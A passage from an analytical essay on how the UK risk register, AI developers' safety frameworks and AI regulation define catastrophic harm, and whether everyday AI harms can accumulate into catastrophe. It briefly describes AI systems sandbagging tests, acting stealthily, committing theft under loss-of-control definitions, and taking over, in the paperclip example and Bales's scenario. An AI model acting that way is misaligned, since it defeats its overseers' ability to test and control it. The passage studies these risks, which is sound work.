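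One other risk, failure of the water supply, has the same pair of scores. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (Rebecca, 2026), written for the Business Continuity Institute, describes these two as the most severe risks that the country faces. Water failure has moved to the top row for impact from the bottom row in the 2025 matrix. The UK Government attributes the increase to further analysis, which found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected.

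### What the worst case leaves out

Officials use a worst case for every risk to avoid comparing the best case for one with the worst case for another, according to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The guidance requires each scenario to be challenging but plausible and to rest on evidence such as accurate data or historical precedent. An older edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, also states that officials chose a challenging case after excluding highly implausible ones.

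The rule excludes the most extreme versions of a risk. A pandemic that killed 10 million people in Britain would be about twelve times as deadly as the one in the register, and someone has to judge whether it is plausible enough to include. If the risk is heavy-tailed, the excluded versions may account for most of the expected deaths. To apply Nordhaus's test and see whether rarer, worse events would change their decision, planners have to write those scenarios themselves.

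The register's 5–25% likelihood also excludes milder pandemics, which are presumably more likely. It applies only to a pandemic as bad as the one described. A news report, *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* (Le Net, 2026), says that UKHSA puts the chance of an influenza or novel coronavirus pandemic above 25% over the same five years. The coronavirus figure need not contradict the register, because UKHSA's scenario has 100,000 deaths in the first year, far fewer than 840,000. The influenza figure is harder to explain, since UKHSA took that scenario from the register. If the news report is right about both diseases, two parts of the same government have given nearly the same event different likelihoods.

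The pandemic scenario also leaves out any slowing of the disease by government measures or changes in people's behaviour. But the separate entry for an emerging infectious disease is based on an outbreak that isolation and contact tracing contain at up to 2,000 cases, of whom up to a quarter die. The difference between the two entries therefore partly reflects whether the response succeeds. Leaving out the response makes sense for deciding how many hospital beds and vaccines the country might need. It is less suitable for estimating expected deaths, because a real government would respond.

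### Why chronic risks have their own document

The 2025 register calls air pollution the largest environmental risk to public health in the UK, but its scenario covers only the emergency part of that risk, a 30-day surge with a moderate impact and a 1–5% likelihood. Officials concede that they cannot, on current evidence, separate the harm these surges cause from the harm of breathing lower levels of pollution for years.

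The 2020 register still included chronic risks, but officials left them out of the 2023 edition. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* explains that emergency planners would find a register of discrete events more usable. Another reason was that the UK Government considers standard estimates of probability and impact less effective for systemic, lasting problems. An analyst can estimate the chance that a storm will occur at least once in five years, but antimicrobial resistance (the ability of germs to survive the drugs meant to kill them) is already happening, so the question is how much worse it will get.

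The *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 therefore uses a different method for its 26 risks, which include climate change, fraud, skills shortages and the use of AI. It draws on evidence about the current state of each risk, uses existing scenarios and workshops to explore possible futures, and maps which chronic and acute risks are most likely to affect each other. It advises organisations to combine several risks in one story, such as one in which criminals use AI to design better ransomware while firms cannot hire enough people to defend their networks. The method is good at finding such combinations, which are easy to miss on a matrix that plots each risk separately.

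But it gives no likelihood or impact scores, so readers can't use it to rank the 26 risks or compare them with the emergencies in the register. For example, the Cabinet Office's 2023 figure for antimicrobial resistance is 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, or 38,000 over five years. If the pandemic would kill 840,000 people and has a 5–25% chance of happening in that time, its expected deaths are between 42,000 and 210,000. That is more than antimicrobial resistance, but only slightly more at the lower end, and the pandemic figure assumes no successful response.

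A year of antimicrobial resistance would score 5 for deaths and 5 for likelihood on the register's scales. Serious and organised crime, which costs the UK at least £37 billion a year, would score the same. Both would be in the top corner of the matrix, where there are no acute risks in 2026.

Officials could fairly object that a year is an arbitrary unit. A month of deaths from antimicrobial resistance would score 4 and a day would score 2, while a pandemic has a beginning and an end. This is a good reason not to put chronic risks on a matrix designed for events, but analysts could still compare the two by deaths or costs over the same five years.

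The government keeps one link between the documents by requiring risk owners to show, at each update, how chronic risks contribute to acute ones. For example, resistance to antibiotics could raise the death toll of a pandemic. The register still excludes deaths that occur outside an emergency.

The division also affects which dramatic scenarios get a score. A parliamentary question in February 2026 was about whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said that the 2025 edition refers to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk. A sudden loss of control would fit the government's definition of an acute risk. As long as officials treat AI only as a chronic risk, they don't have to publish a likelihood for it.

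### What the matrix hides

Two risks in the 5–25% column can differ fivefold in probability. The top row covers a much wider range, because it includes every event with more than 1,000 deaths. An accident with a 5% chance of killing 1,001 people has about 50 expected deaths, while a pandemic with a 25% chance of killing 840,000 has 210,000, about 4,200 times as many, yet both would go in the same cell. If the scale for deaths continued in the same roughly fivefold steps, the pandemic would score 9. UKHSA's top category starts at 5,001 deaths, but it has no upper limit either.

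The lowest likelihood column has no lower limit. B's chance over five years is about 0.05%, so it belongs there, along with threats a thousand times less likely. If the planner is unsure of B's yearly probability and averages the five equally plausible values from the previous section, the five-year chance becomes about 1.1%, and B moves two columns to the right. Two planners with the same evidence could place B differently if one uses the middle estimate and the other uses the average.

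Risk matrices turn categories of frequency and severity into a priority rating. The best-known formal criticism of them is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, possibly less than 10%. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

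A simple matrix can give a higher rating to the risk with the lower expected loss. Suppose that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and that anything above 0.5 counts as high. A risk with two low values gets a low rating, and a risk with one high value gets a medium rating. A risk with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 then gets a medium rating, and its expected loss is 0.065. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 gets a low rating, although its expected loss is 0.14, more than twice as large. Cox showed that when more frequent risks tend to be less severe, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Many natural hazards and accidents follow that pattern.

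The British scales avoid the worst of this for moderate risks. Likelihood and deaths both rise in roughly fivefold steps, so adding the two scores gives a rough ranking by expected deaths. If two risks' totals differ by one, the ranking can still be wrong, but only by a factor of about five, and if they differ by two or more, it is right. This works only where the categories have upper and lower limits, so it fails in the top row, which contains the catastrophes. It also considers only deaths, while the official impact score combines seven kinds of harm.

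Cox also argued that a matrix cannot show how to divide a budget. The likelihood and impact scores do not show how cheaply a risk can be reduced, and the handrails came first in the previous section because they reduced risk cheaply.

How officials divide up a risk also affects its position. The register lists coastal, river and surface-water flooding separately. If each had a 3% chance in five years and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 9%, enough to move a single entry for flooding one column higher. Real floods often share a cause, which would make the combined chance smaller. Officials group the most sensitive risks and plot each group's average position, so a dot may be in a cell where none of the group's risks belong.

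### The short horizon

The register assesses malicious risks over two years and non-malicious risks over five, so equally frequent events can appear in different columns. If a cyberattack and an accidental failure each have a 1.5% chance of happening every year, the attack has about a 3% chance over two years and scores 3, while the accident has about a 7% chance over five years and scores 4. A risk in a higher column is therefore not always more likely in a given year.

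A short horizon can also hide a growing danger. For example, a hazard whose yearly chance starts at 0.02% and doubles every four years has about a 0.15% chance of occurring within five years, which puts it in the lowest column. A hazard with a steady 0.3% yearly chance reaches 1.5% and goes two columns higher. Over 30 years, though, the growing hazard is more likely, at about 17% compared with 9% for the steady one.

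Officials would eventually notice the growth, because they now update the assessment as evidence arrives instead of waiting for a new edition. In this example, the growing hazard would reach the 1–5% column after about 11 years. That may be soon enough to write an evacuation plan, but it could be too late for a new class of antibiotics or a sea wall if either takes decades to deliver.

UKHSA's concern is justified for diseases spread by mosquitoes and ticks, such as West Nile virus. They score low over five years, but the agency expects them to become a bigger problem as UK conditions grow more favourable for transmission. It warns that neglecting a risk because it is minor now can make it more serious later, because nobody takes early precautions. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* looks 20 years ahead and beyond in its advice to organisations, so it can cover part of this gap. But it gives no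 probabilities, and both documents may miss a hazard that is sudden and also growing.

### Is the matrix only for planning?

Defenders of the matrix usually say that nobody should use it to set budgets. In the foreword to an internal edition of the assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), two senior officials tell readers to focus on the planning that results from the risks rather than each risk's position on the matrix. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on the academy's review of the method, likewise describes how departments and local emergency planners use the assessment to write response plans and build the means to carry them out.

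Planners can do much of this work without precise rankings. Many emergencies have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity, so the government builds general capabilities that it can use whatever the cause. A hospital, for example, needs backup power whether a storm or a cyberattack cuts the supply. The list therefore has to include a good range of emergencies, but whether the chance of one is 6% or 20% matters little. The scenario is more useful to planners than the scores because it includes details that a hospital manager can plan for, such as 1.34 million extra patients.

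Jarvis (2026) gave a related answer about emergencies that coincide, saying in *National Security* that officials encourage policy makers to look for linked and compound risks at every update. This is also a planning exercise, and it makes up for some of what the matrix misses by plotting risks separately.

The defence is sound within limits, but the government does not keep to it. Its guide to the 2026 register says the common scales let practitioners compare threats "accurately" and prioritise their actions, and it identifies the most significant risks by likelihood and impact. Readers will naturally treat such a list as a ranking. Someone also has to decide how large the general capabilities should be and how much to spend on emergencies compared with chronic harms. A minister choosing between a larger vaccine stockpile and research into new antibiotics needs to know how many deaths each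 would prevent per pound. The pandemic's position on the matrix does not show this, and antimicrobial resistance is not on the matrix.

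## How do AI developers and regulators decide which harms count as catastrophic?

Antimicrobial resistance is not on the British matrix because the deaths it causes do not occur as a single emergency. AI developers make a similar distinction when they decide which dangers can delay the release of a new model. Since the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve have published safety frameworks, their policies for finding, testing for and guarding against catastrophic harm from their most capable ("frontier") models.

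OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tests its models before release for the dangers on its list of catastrophic risks, and can stop a release because of them. It handles other dangers through usage rules and staff who look for misuse after release. Developers disagree about which dangers belong on such a list.

### OpenAI's five tests

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability, such as a model's ability to find flaws in software, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. OpenAI based these criteria partly on an earlier framework from Meta.

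| Test | OpenAI's definition |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace "a causal pathway for a severe harm in the capability area", and frontier AI enables it |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of "capabilities that closely track the potential for the severe harm" |
| Severe | The area contains "a plausible threat model" that "would create severe harm" |
| Net new | The outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with tools from about 2021 and no frontier AI. The description includes its scale, its cost and who causes it |
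| Instantaneous or irremediable | The severe harms are "immediately felt", or else "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" |

OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

OpenAI's framework has three tracked areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI has begun rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but it still uses these levels. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached Critical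 for cybersecurity, and it gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

A capability has to pass all five tests, so a very high score on one cannot make up for failing another. For example, a nuclear attack would clearly be severe, but in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked list to a list of research topics. It said that it cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting because much of the necessary knowledge is classified. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material.

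None of the tests sets a minimum probability. A causal pathway with a 1 in a billion chance each year of killing 5,000 people could pass, although its expected loss is 0.000005 deaths a year. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The tests therefore can't be used to rank the tracked areas by expected loss, which isn't what they were designed for.

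These criteria make more sense as a way to find harms that a developer has to deal with before release. One reason to require measurability is that a company can hold back a model only if it has a result to act on. The company may be able to notice and correct a slow, reversible harm after release, but it may not have that chance with an epidemic. OpenAI adds that it set a high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many smaller harms.

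The fixed 2021 baseline helps OpenAI account for danger that builds up gradually. If OpenAI compared each new model with competitors' latest releases instead, each model could seem to add little danger even as the total rose. However, another clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

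### Three harms put through the tests

OpenAI tracks biological weapons and has excluded persuasion from the risks it tracks, but its framework does not give either a score on each test. The framework mentions emotional well-being only as something the company studies elsewhere, and it does not classify emotional dependence on chatbots. The entries below are therefore an interpretation of OpenAI's definitions, except for the overall results for biological weapons and persuasion, which are OpenAI's own.

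| Test | Help with biological weapons | Mass political persuasion | Emotional dependence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Pass for a changed election, doubtful for mass deaths | Pass |
| Measurable | Pass, through proxies | Doubtful | Doubtful before release |
| Severe | Pass | Fail | Depends on how the analyst adds up cases |
| Net new | Pass | Pass, because of scale and cost | Probably pass, because of scale |
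| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass as irremediable | Depends on the harm | Fail |

In OpenAI's biological threat model, an AI model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Some experts could already create such threats without AI in 2021, so the change is that novices could do it too. OpenAI tests how well models answer questions about five stages of creating a threat. These tests measure knowledge, so a good score does not prove that a novice could carry out an attack.

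Timing is the hardest criterion for biological weapons to meet. An epidemic takes weeks or months to spread, so most deaths are not immediate, and isolation or vaccines might prevent some of them. The risk still meets the criterion if such measures would come too late. OpenAI expects that society would have few safeguards against a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, and that millions could die.

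Suppose a government uses chatbots to send every voter in another country a personalised argument, and this changes the result of an election. Propaganda is old, but a campaign that once needed thousands of writers now needs very few, so the outcome is net new in scale and cost. It does not meet the severity criterion, because a changed election kills nobody directly and has no agreed dollar value. An analyst could extend the scenario to a war or an economic collapse, but each added step makes it less likely and harder to measure.

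Whether the harm from persuasion is instantaneous or irremediable depends on what it damages. An election result takes effect on a known date and is hard to reverse, while trust in the news can decline gradually over years. The severity criterion most clearly excludes political persuasion, partly because OpenAI measures harm in casualties and dollars.

Emotional dependence could pass the test of severity. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot has 500 million users and that dependence on it gravely injures 1 in 100,000 of them each year. Those 5,000 injuries a year would be enough for OpenAI's definition, because it doesn't require a single event. The definition doesn't specify a period either. This matters if the injuries are ten times rarer, because at 500 a year they would take four years to reach 2,000. British officials have the same problem with antimicrobial resistance.

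The requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable would still exclude it. The injuries happen one at a time, and the company could change the model, warn users or limit long sessions before the total grew. A death is irreversible for the person who dies, of course, but OpenAI's wording seems to concern whether anyone could limit the severe harm as a whole. Measurement is difficult as well. Developers can check in simulated conversations whether a model encourages attachment, but a real user's dependence may take months to develop. Even strong evidence of a large toll would not get emotional dependence onto the tracked list, unless it also showed that nobody could respond in time. (Some researchers think gradual harms can themselves become catastrophic.)

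Some common harms can meet the tests. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity partly because a model could automate existing attacks and greatly increase their number. A wave of ordinary ransomware attacks could count, because each one does immediate damage and the losses can be totaled in dollars.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 and gave two main reasons in its new framework. It said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which depend on a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. For example, OpenAI supported state bills in Florida and California on showing where AI-generated content comes from.

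According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company instead restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and covers persuasion in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, under the new version, models should help users make their own decisions, but OpenAI admitted that its current models don't fully follow it.

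Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that OpenAI would no longer assess, before releasing a model, whether it could manipulate people. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated content, called the decision a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks a lower priority just as AI systems get closer to posing them. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe was more cautious, saying that AI's persuasive power in politics was still contested.

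An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, thought the change was reasonable. He argued that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with weapons. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, but the same ability could presumably be used to spread them. A higher persuasion score could therefore be good or bad, whereas more help for a novice who wants to make a weapon is always worse.

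This is a fair argument against relying on a single persuasion score, but a weaker one for removing persuasion altogether. OpenAI created its list of research topics for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet pass the five tests. The list includes sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. OpenAI could have put persuasion there while it developed better measurements. It didn't, so the difficulty of testing can't have been its only reason. Most likely, OpenAI did not expect persuasion to cause what it defines as severe harm.

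Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said the decision ignored context because persuasion could be existentially dangerous to individuals, such as children, or to people under authoritarian governments. A test based on thousands of casualties will miss this kind of danger. OpenAI could answer that the Preparedness Framework was never meant to cover it and that other policies do, but the policies it listed don't set a level of persuasive ability at which it would hold back a model. They also depend on someone noticing a manipulation campaign after it has begun, and its targets may not know that anyone is manipulating them.

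### How other developers choose

Google DeepMind added persuasion to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped it from its own. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm.

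Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) was published in April 2026 and was still the newest version in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Google starts from a foreseeable path to severe harm and works out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. It calls the result a critical capability level and has defined five, including one for manipulation that it still labels exploratory. For weapons, the relevant harm is "additional expected harm at severe scale", so a low probability can in principle offset a large loss, which OpenAI's tests do not allow.

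Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has defined only two, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for models that can act stealthily and understand their own situation. A manipulation campaign that did significant but not severe harm would fall below Google's only threshold for manipulation. Emotional dependence would probably fall outside it too, because the threshold concerns misuse and a user can become dependent without anyone intending it.

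Google assesses its models for manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on manipulation threat models, capability assessment and outside testing. This weakens the claim that developers cannot test persuasion before release, but it does not show whether a high score would predict severe harm in the world. Judging by their headings, Google's evaluations of misuse safeguards cover only cybersecurity and CBRN weapons.

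Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a more general rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Anthropic's promise to show convincingly, whenever a model needs comprehensive testing, that it has identified the "most likely and consequential" threat models. Unlike OpenAI's five tests, this rule mentions likelihood, but Anthropic decides what is likely or consequential enough. Google DeepMind was the only developer in the assessment to cover all four of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and automated AI research, so Anthropic's policy must have left out at least one. The rule quoted here predates version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic published in February 2026.

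Other developers define catastrophic harm very differently. Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, which are mundane harms individually. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. Such an attack would meet xAI's threshold if it killed 500 people, but OpenAI's threshold would require several times as many casualties or enormous economic damage.

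### What the developers have not published

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what the companies promise in these documents, and a company might do more in private or fail to keep its promises. The researchers also set an ambitious standard on purpose, so what a framework omits is more informative than its total score.

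Nine of the twelve developers monitor between two and four kinds of risk, but most do not explain why they chose them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they excluded other risks. OpenAI and Meta stood out for publishing selection criteria, but neither explained why the risks it left out did not meet them. Although Cohere scored lowest overall, it said it excluded nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because studies of these dangers lacked mature methods and often had no clear threat model.

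The objection to OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable also applies to Cohere's reason. Immature research makes a probability more uncertain, but it isn't evidence that the probability is low. For Scenario B, the rare event that could kill 10 million people, such uncertainty raised the expected loss. Cohere's approach would remove B from the list until better studies appeared, and if every developer did the same, fewer people would have a reason to do those studies.

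Published threat models are rare. The SaferAI researchers found concrete scenarios or causal pathways only in Meta's and xAI's frameworks. The best example they found was xAI's five-step description of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. No developer published a probability or severity score for any of its risk models, so outsiders can't rank a developer's scenarios against each other or against harms it left out.

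Some developers have parts of a method for ranking harms. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high, but doesn't connect these ratings to threat models. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but apparently not for particular scenarios. The researchers found that no company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties, for example, doesn't specify whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million chance of crossing it.

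The developers are also badly prepared for dangers that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the earlier version, set up a dedicated workstream to look for "unknown unknowns" and add new categories as they emerged. In the 2025 assessment, every developer scored 10% or less for processes to identify new kinds of risk. Developers who work from a fixed list can become very good at testing for familiar catastrophes and still miss a new one.

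### How legal duties can widen the list

Regulation now influences which harms companies put on their lists. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have legal duties under the AI Act, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. The code requires a safety framework that meets specified criteria. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework, based mainly on the code's safety chapter, in which a developer identifies risks, analyses them and then decides whether they are acceptable.

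Manipulation was controversial while officials were drafting the code. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about the latest draft, which made it voluntary to test whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. Earlier drafts had required these tests.

OpenAI put manipulation back on one of its lists a year later, in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of the EU code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers four kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its description of manipulation includes election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes, so interference that changed an election could count as a systemic risk without causing thousands of deaths.

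The threshold for casualties is also much lower. OpenAI's legal definition includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework means at least 2,000, the legal threshold for casualties is at least 40 times lower. The financial threshold is at least 200 times lower. OpenAI uses one definition to satisfy both laws, so the 50-death and $1 billion figures may not come from the EU's law.

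The definition of loss of control is also broad, and includes actions by an AI system that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. A single theft by an AI agent would be far from a catastrophe, but it could be a precursor, a smaller event that completes some of the steps leading to one. The Preparedness Framework treats the ability to act autonomously for long periods only as a research topic, while the legal framework has three tiers for loss of control. OpenAI calls most of that tier system exploratory.

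OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the legal document as an application of it, so the company now has two definitions of the harms that matter most. Neither covers emotional dependence unless someone interprets manipulation very broadly. Even if emotional dependence led to more than 50 deaths, they would probably not come from a single incident.

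So far, the law has changed OpenAI's list of risks more than how the company handles manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and it has set no tiers for it. It still thinks monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand, which is close to its position when it dropped persuasion in 2025. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A violation involving manipulation would be especially hard to prove, because OpenAI has not said how manipulative a model would have to be for the company to refuse to release it.

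## Can everyday harms add up to a catastrophe?

Harms that kill people one at a time can reach any total if they continue long enough. At 7,600 deaths a year, antimicrobial resistance would take about 110 years to kill as many people in Britain as the pandemic scenario in the national risk register. Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but some philosophers and AI researchers make a stronger claim, that common harms from AI could weaken a society until it suffers a loss it cannot recover from.

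If everyday harms can add up to a catastrophe, developers have less reason to leave slow harms off their lists of catastrophic risks. Emotional dependence on chatbots did not meet OpenAI's criteria mainly because somebody could probably respond before the harm grew. But other harms might already have weakened the companies, regulators and health services that would have to respond.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

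An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual example is an extremely capable AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It takes over computers, factories and power grids, and each gain makes the next one easier, until nobody can stop it.

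Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Many AI systems do the damage, each in its own part of society, and none is an existential threat alone. The damage spreads along particular connections, such as from the job market to politics, whereas the paperclip maker can reach everything at once.

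Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions of greenhouse gas add up to a significant total. The comparison is limited because scientists can measure the gas in the atmosphere in a single unit, but there is no common unit for lost trust, lost jobs and stolen data.

### From separate harms to a blackout

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a thought experiment set in 2040. She calls it MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

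At first the harms in the scenario look separate. Personalised propaganda and faked recordings make it hard to hold a public debate. Criminals hack household devices, steal identities and link the devices into networks that can attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens more closely, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth.

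Some of these harms reinforce themselves or each other. People who fall for propaganda once are easier to fool again. Citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken. Automated traders react to one another and make markets less stable.

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable financial markets crash, and riots follow. Governments struggle to restore order because people no longer trust what they read. Failures of AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Countries busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

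This trigger is itself a dramatic scenario. An attack on that scale would do enormous damage even to a healthy society, and developers who test for cyberattacks already worry about it. The earlier harms mainly affect whether society recovers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, whether society is healthy or weakened. If a healthy society would fail to recover from 1 attack in 1,000 and a weakened one from 1 in 20, the weakening raises the yearly chance of permanent collapse from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000.

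Analysts could therefore include everyday harms in a threat model for a cyberattack by estimating how much those harms reduce the chance of recovery. Kasirzadeh does not estimate this, and she says researchers still need methods for calculating how smaller risks combine.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their work and thinking. This catastrophe could happen without a blackout, war or sudden jump in AI's abilities.

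People have influence because they vote and choose what to buy, and because economies and governments cannot run without them. An employer who needs workers has to offer them acceptable pay, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers cannot ignore them all. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, this second kind of influence shrinks, even if people still vote and shop as before.

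People who earn less have less say over what companies produce. The state may come to depend on AI companies for taxes and on AI systems for administration and policing, so its leaders need less cooperation from the public. Culture changes too, as AI produces more of what people read and watch. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an online review of the paper, describes its point about culture as especially strong. Until now, a culture whose members could not work and feed themselves would have died out, but that limit disappears once AI can do the work.

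Losses in each area make losses in the others more likely. A company that earns a lot with few employees can pay for lobbying for further automation, and a government that depends on the company's taxes has a reason to agree. If AI-made news and entertainment present the change as normal, fewer voters object, which makes it harder for voters to claim a share of the company's income. Nobody has to intend the result, because a company or country that refuses to automate may lose to one that automates.

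According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and will never have a realistic way to get it back. Handing decisions to machines does not meet this definition by itself, and it is much harder to show that a loss is permanent than to show that people have delegated a decision. For example, a hospital that lets software schedule operations can switch back next month. If it has dismissed the staff who knew how to do it, switching back takes longer, but the hospital can still train new staff.

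*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with language models for cases where a user ends up with a distorted view of reality or makes value judgements that are not really their own. It does not treat deferring to an AI as harmful in itself, and it describes the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear as more permanent, structural and pervasive than these cases. Even many harmful conversations would therefore be only weak evidence that society as a whole was losing control.

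Other writers make bolder claims about how likely disempowerment is and what drives it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls it the baseline scenario even if AI systems do what their users and developers want, and thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) attributes disempowerment mainly to governments that concentrate on highly visible but unimportant issues. Each time officials bypass human judgement to save money, they lose some of the expertise they would later need to challenge an AI's decision. This may well happen, but short-sightedness is probably not the whole explanation, because a far-sighted government would still face competitive pressure to automate.

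### Bales's polycrisis

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a related argument into three claims that critics can dispute separately: AI will cause several distinct harms, those harms will make each other much worse, and together they will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no single government or company dominates the world at the start, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds anything like the paperclip maker.

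He supports the second claim mainly with harms that make a society worse at dealing with other harms. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Frequent attacks and accidents use up money and staff, as Covid did in British hospitals, and people can grow tired of responding to one disaster after another. Rich people have the most power to act but may have less reason to than others, because they can pay for private hospitals and gated communities. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong.

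Kasirzadeh's thought experiment ends in collapse after a trigger, but Bales describes three other endings. Power could become extremely concentrated, for instance in a dictatorship that lasts indefinitely. People could hand most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests or pursue imperfect measures such as GDP. This ending closely resembles gradual disempowerment. Or an AI could seize control of a society that everyday harms had already weakened. The AI could succeed with less ability, because people would already have given AI systems much of the power and would find it harder to organise against them.

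The model seems to require governments to become both weaker and stronger, since unrest reduces their power but a lasting dictatorship requires a lot of it. Bales replies that some states could weaken while others grew stronger, or that a weak state could fall to an authoritarian coup and then become powerful. Both are possible, but an analyst would have to estimate how likely these extra steps are.

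Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, much as NASA studies how a mission might fail without expecting it to. He sets aside most of AI's benefits, such as the chance that it will help cyber defenders more than attackers. That makes sense for describing how things could go badly wrong, but anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe would have to account for those benefits.

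### Why gradual harms are easy to miss

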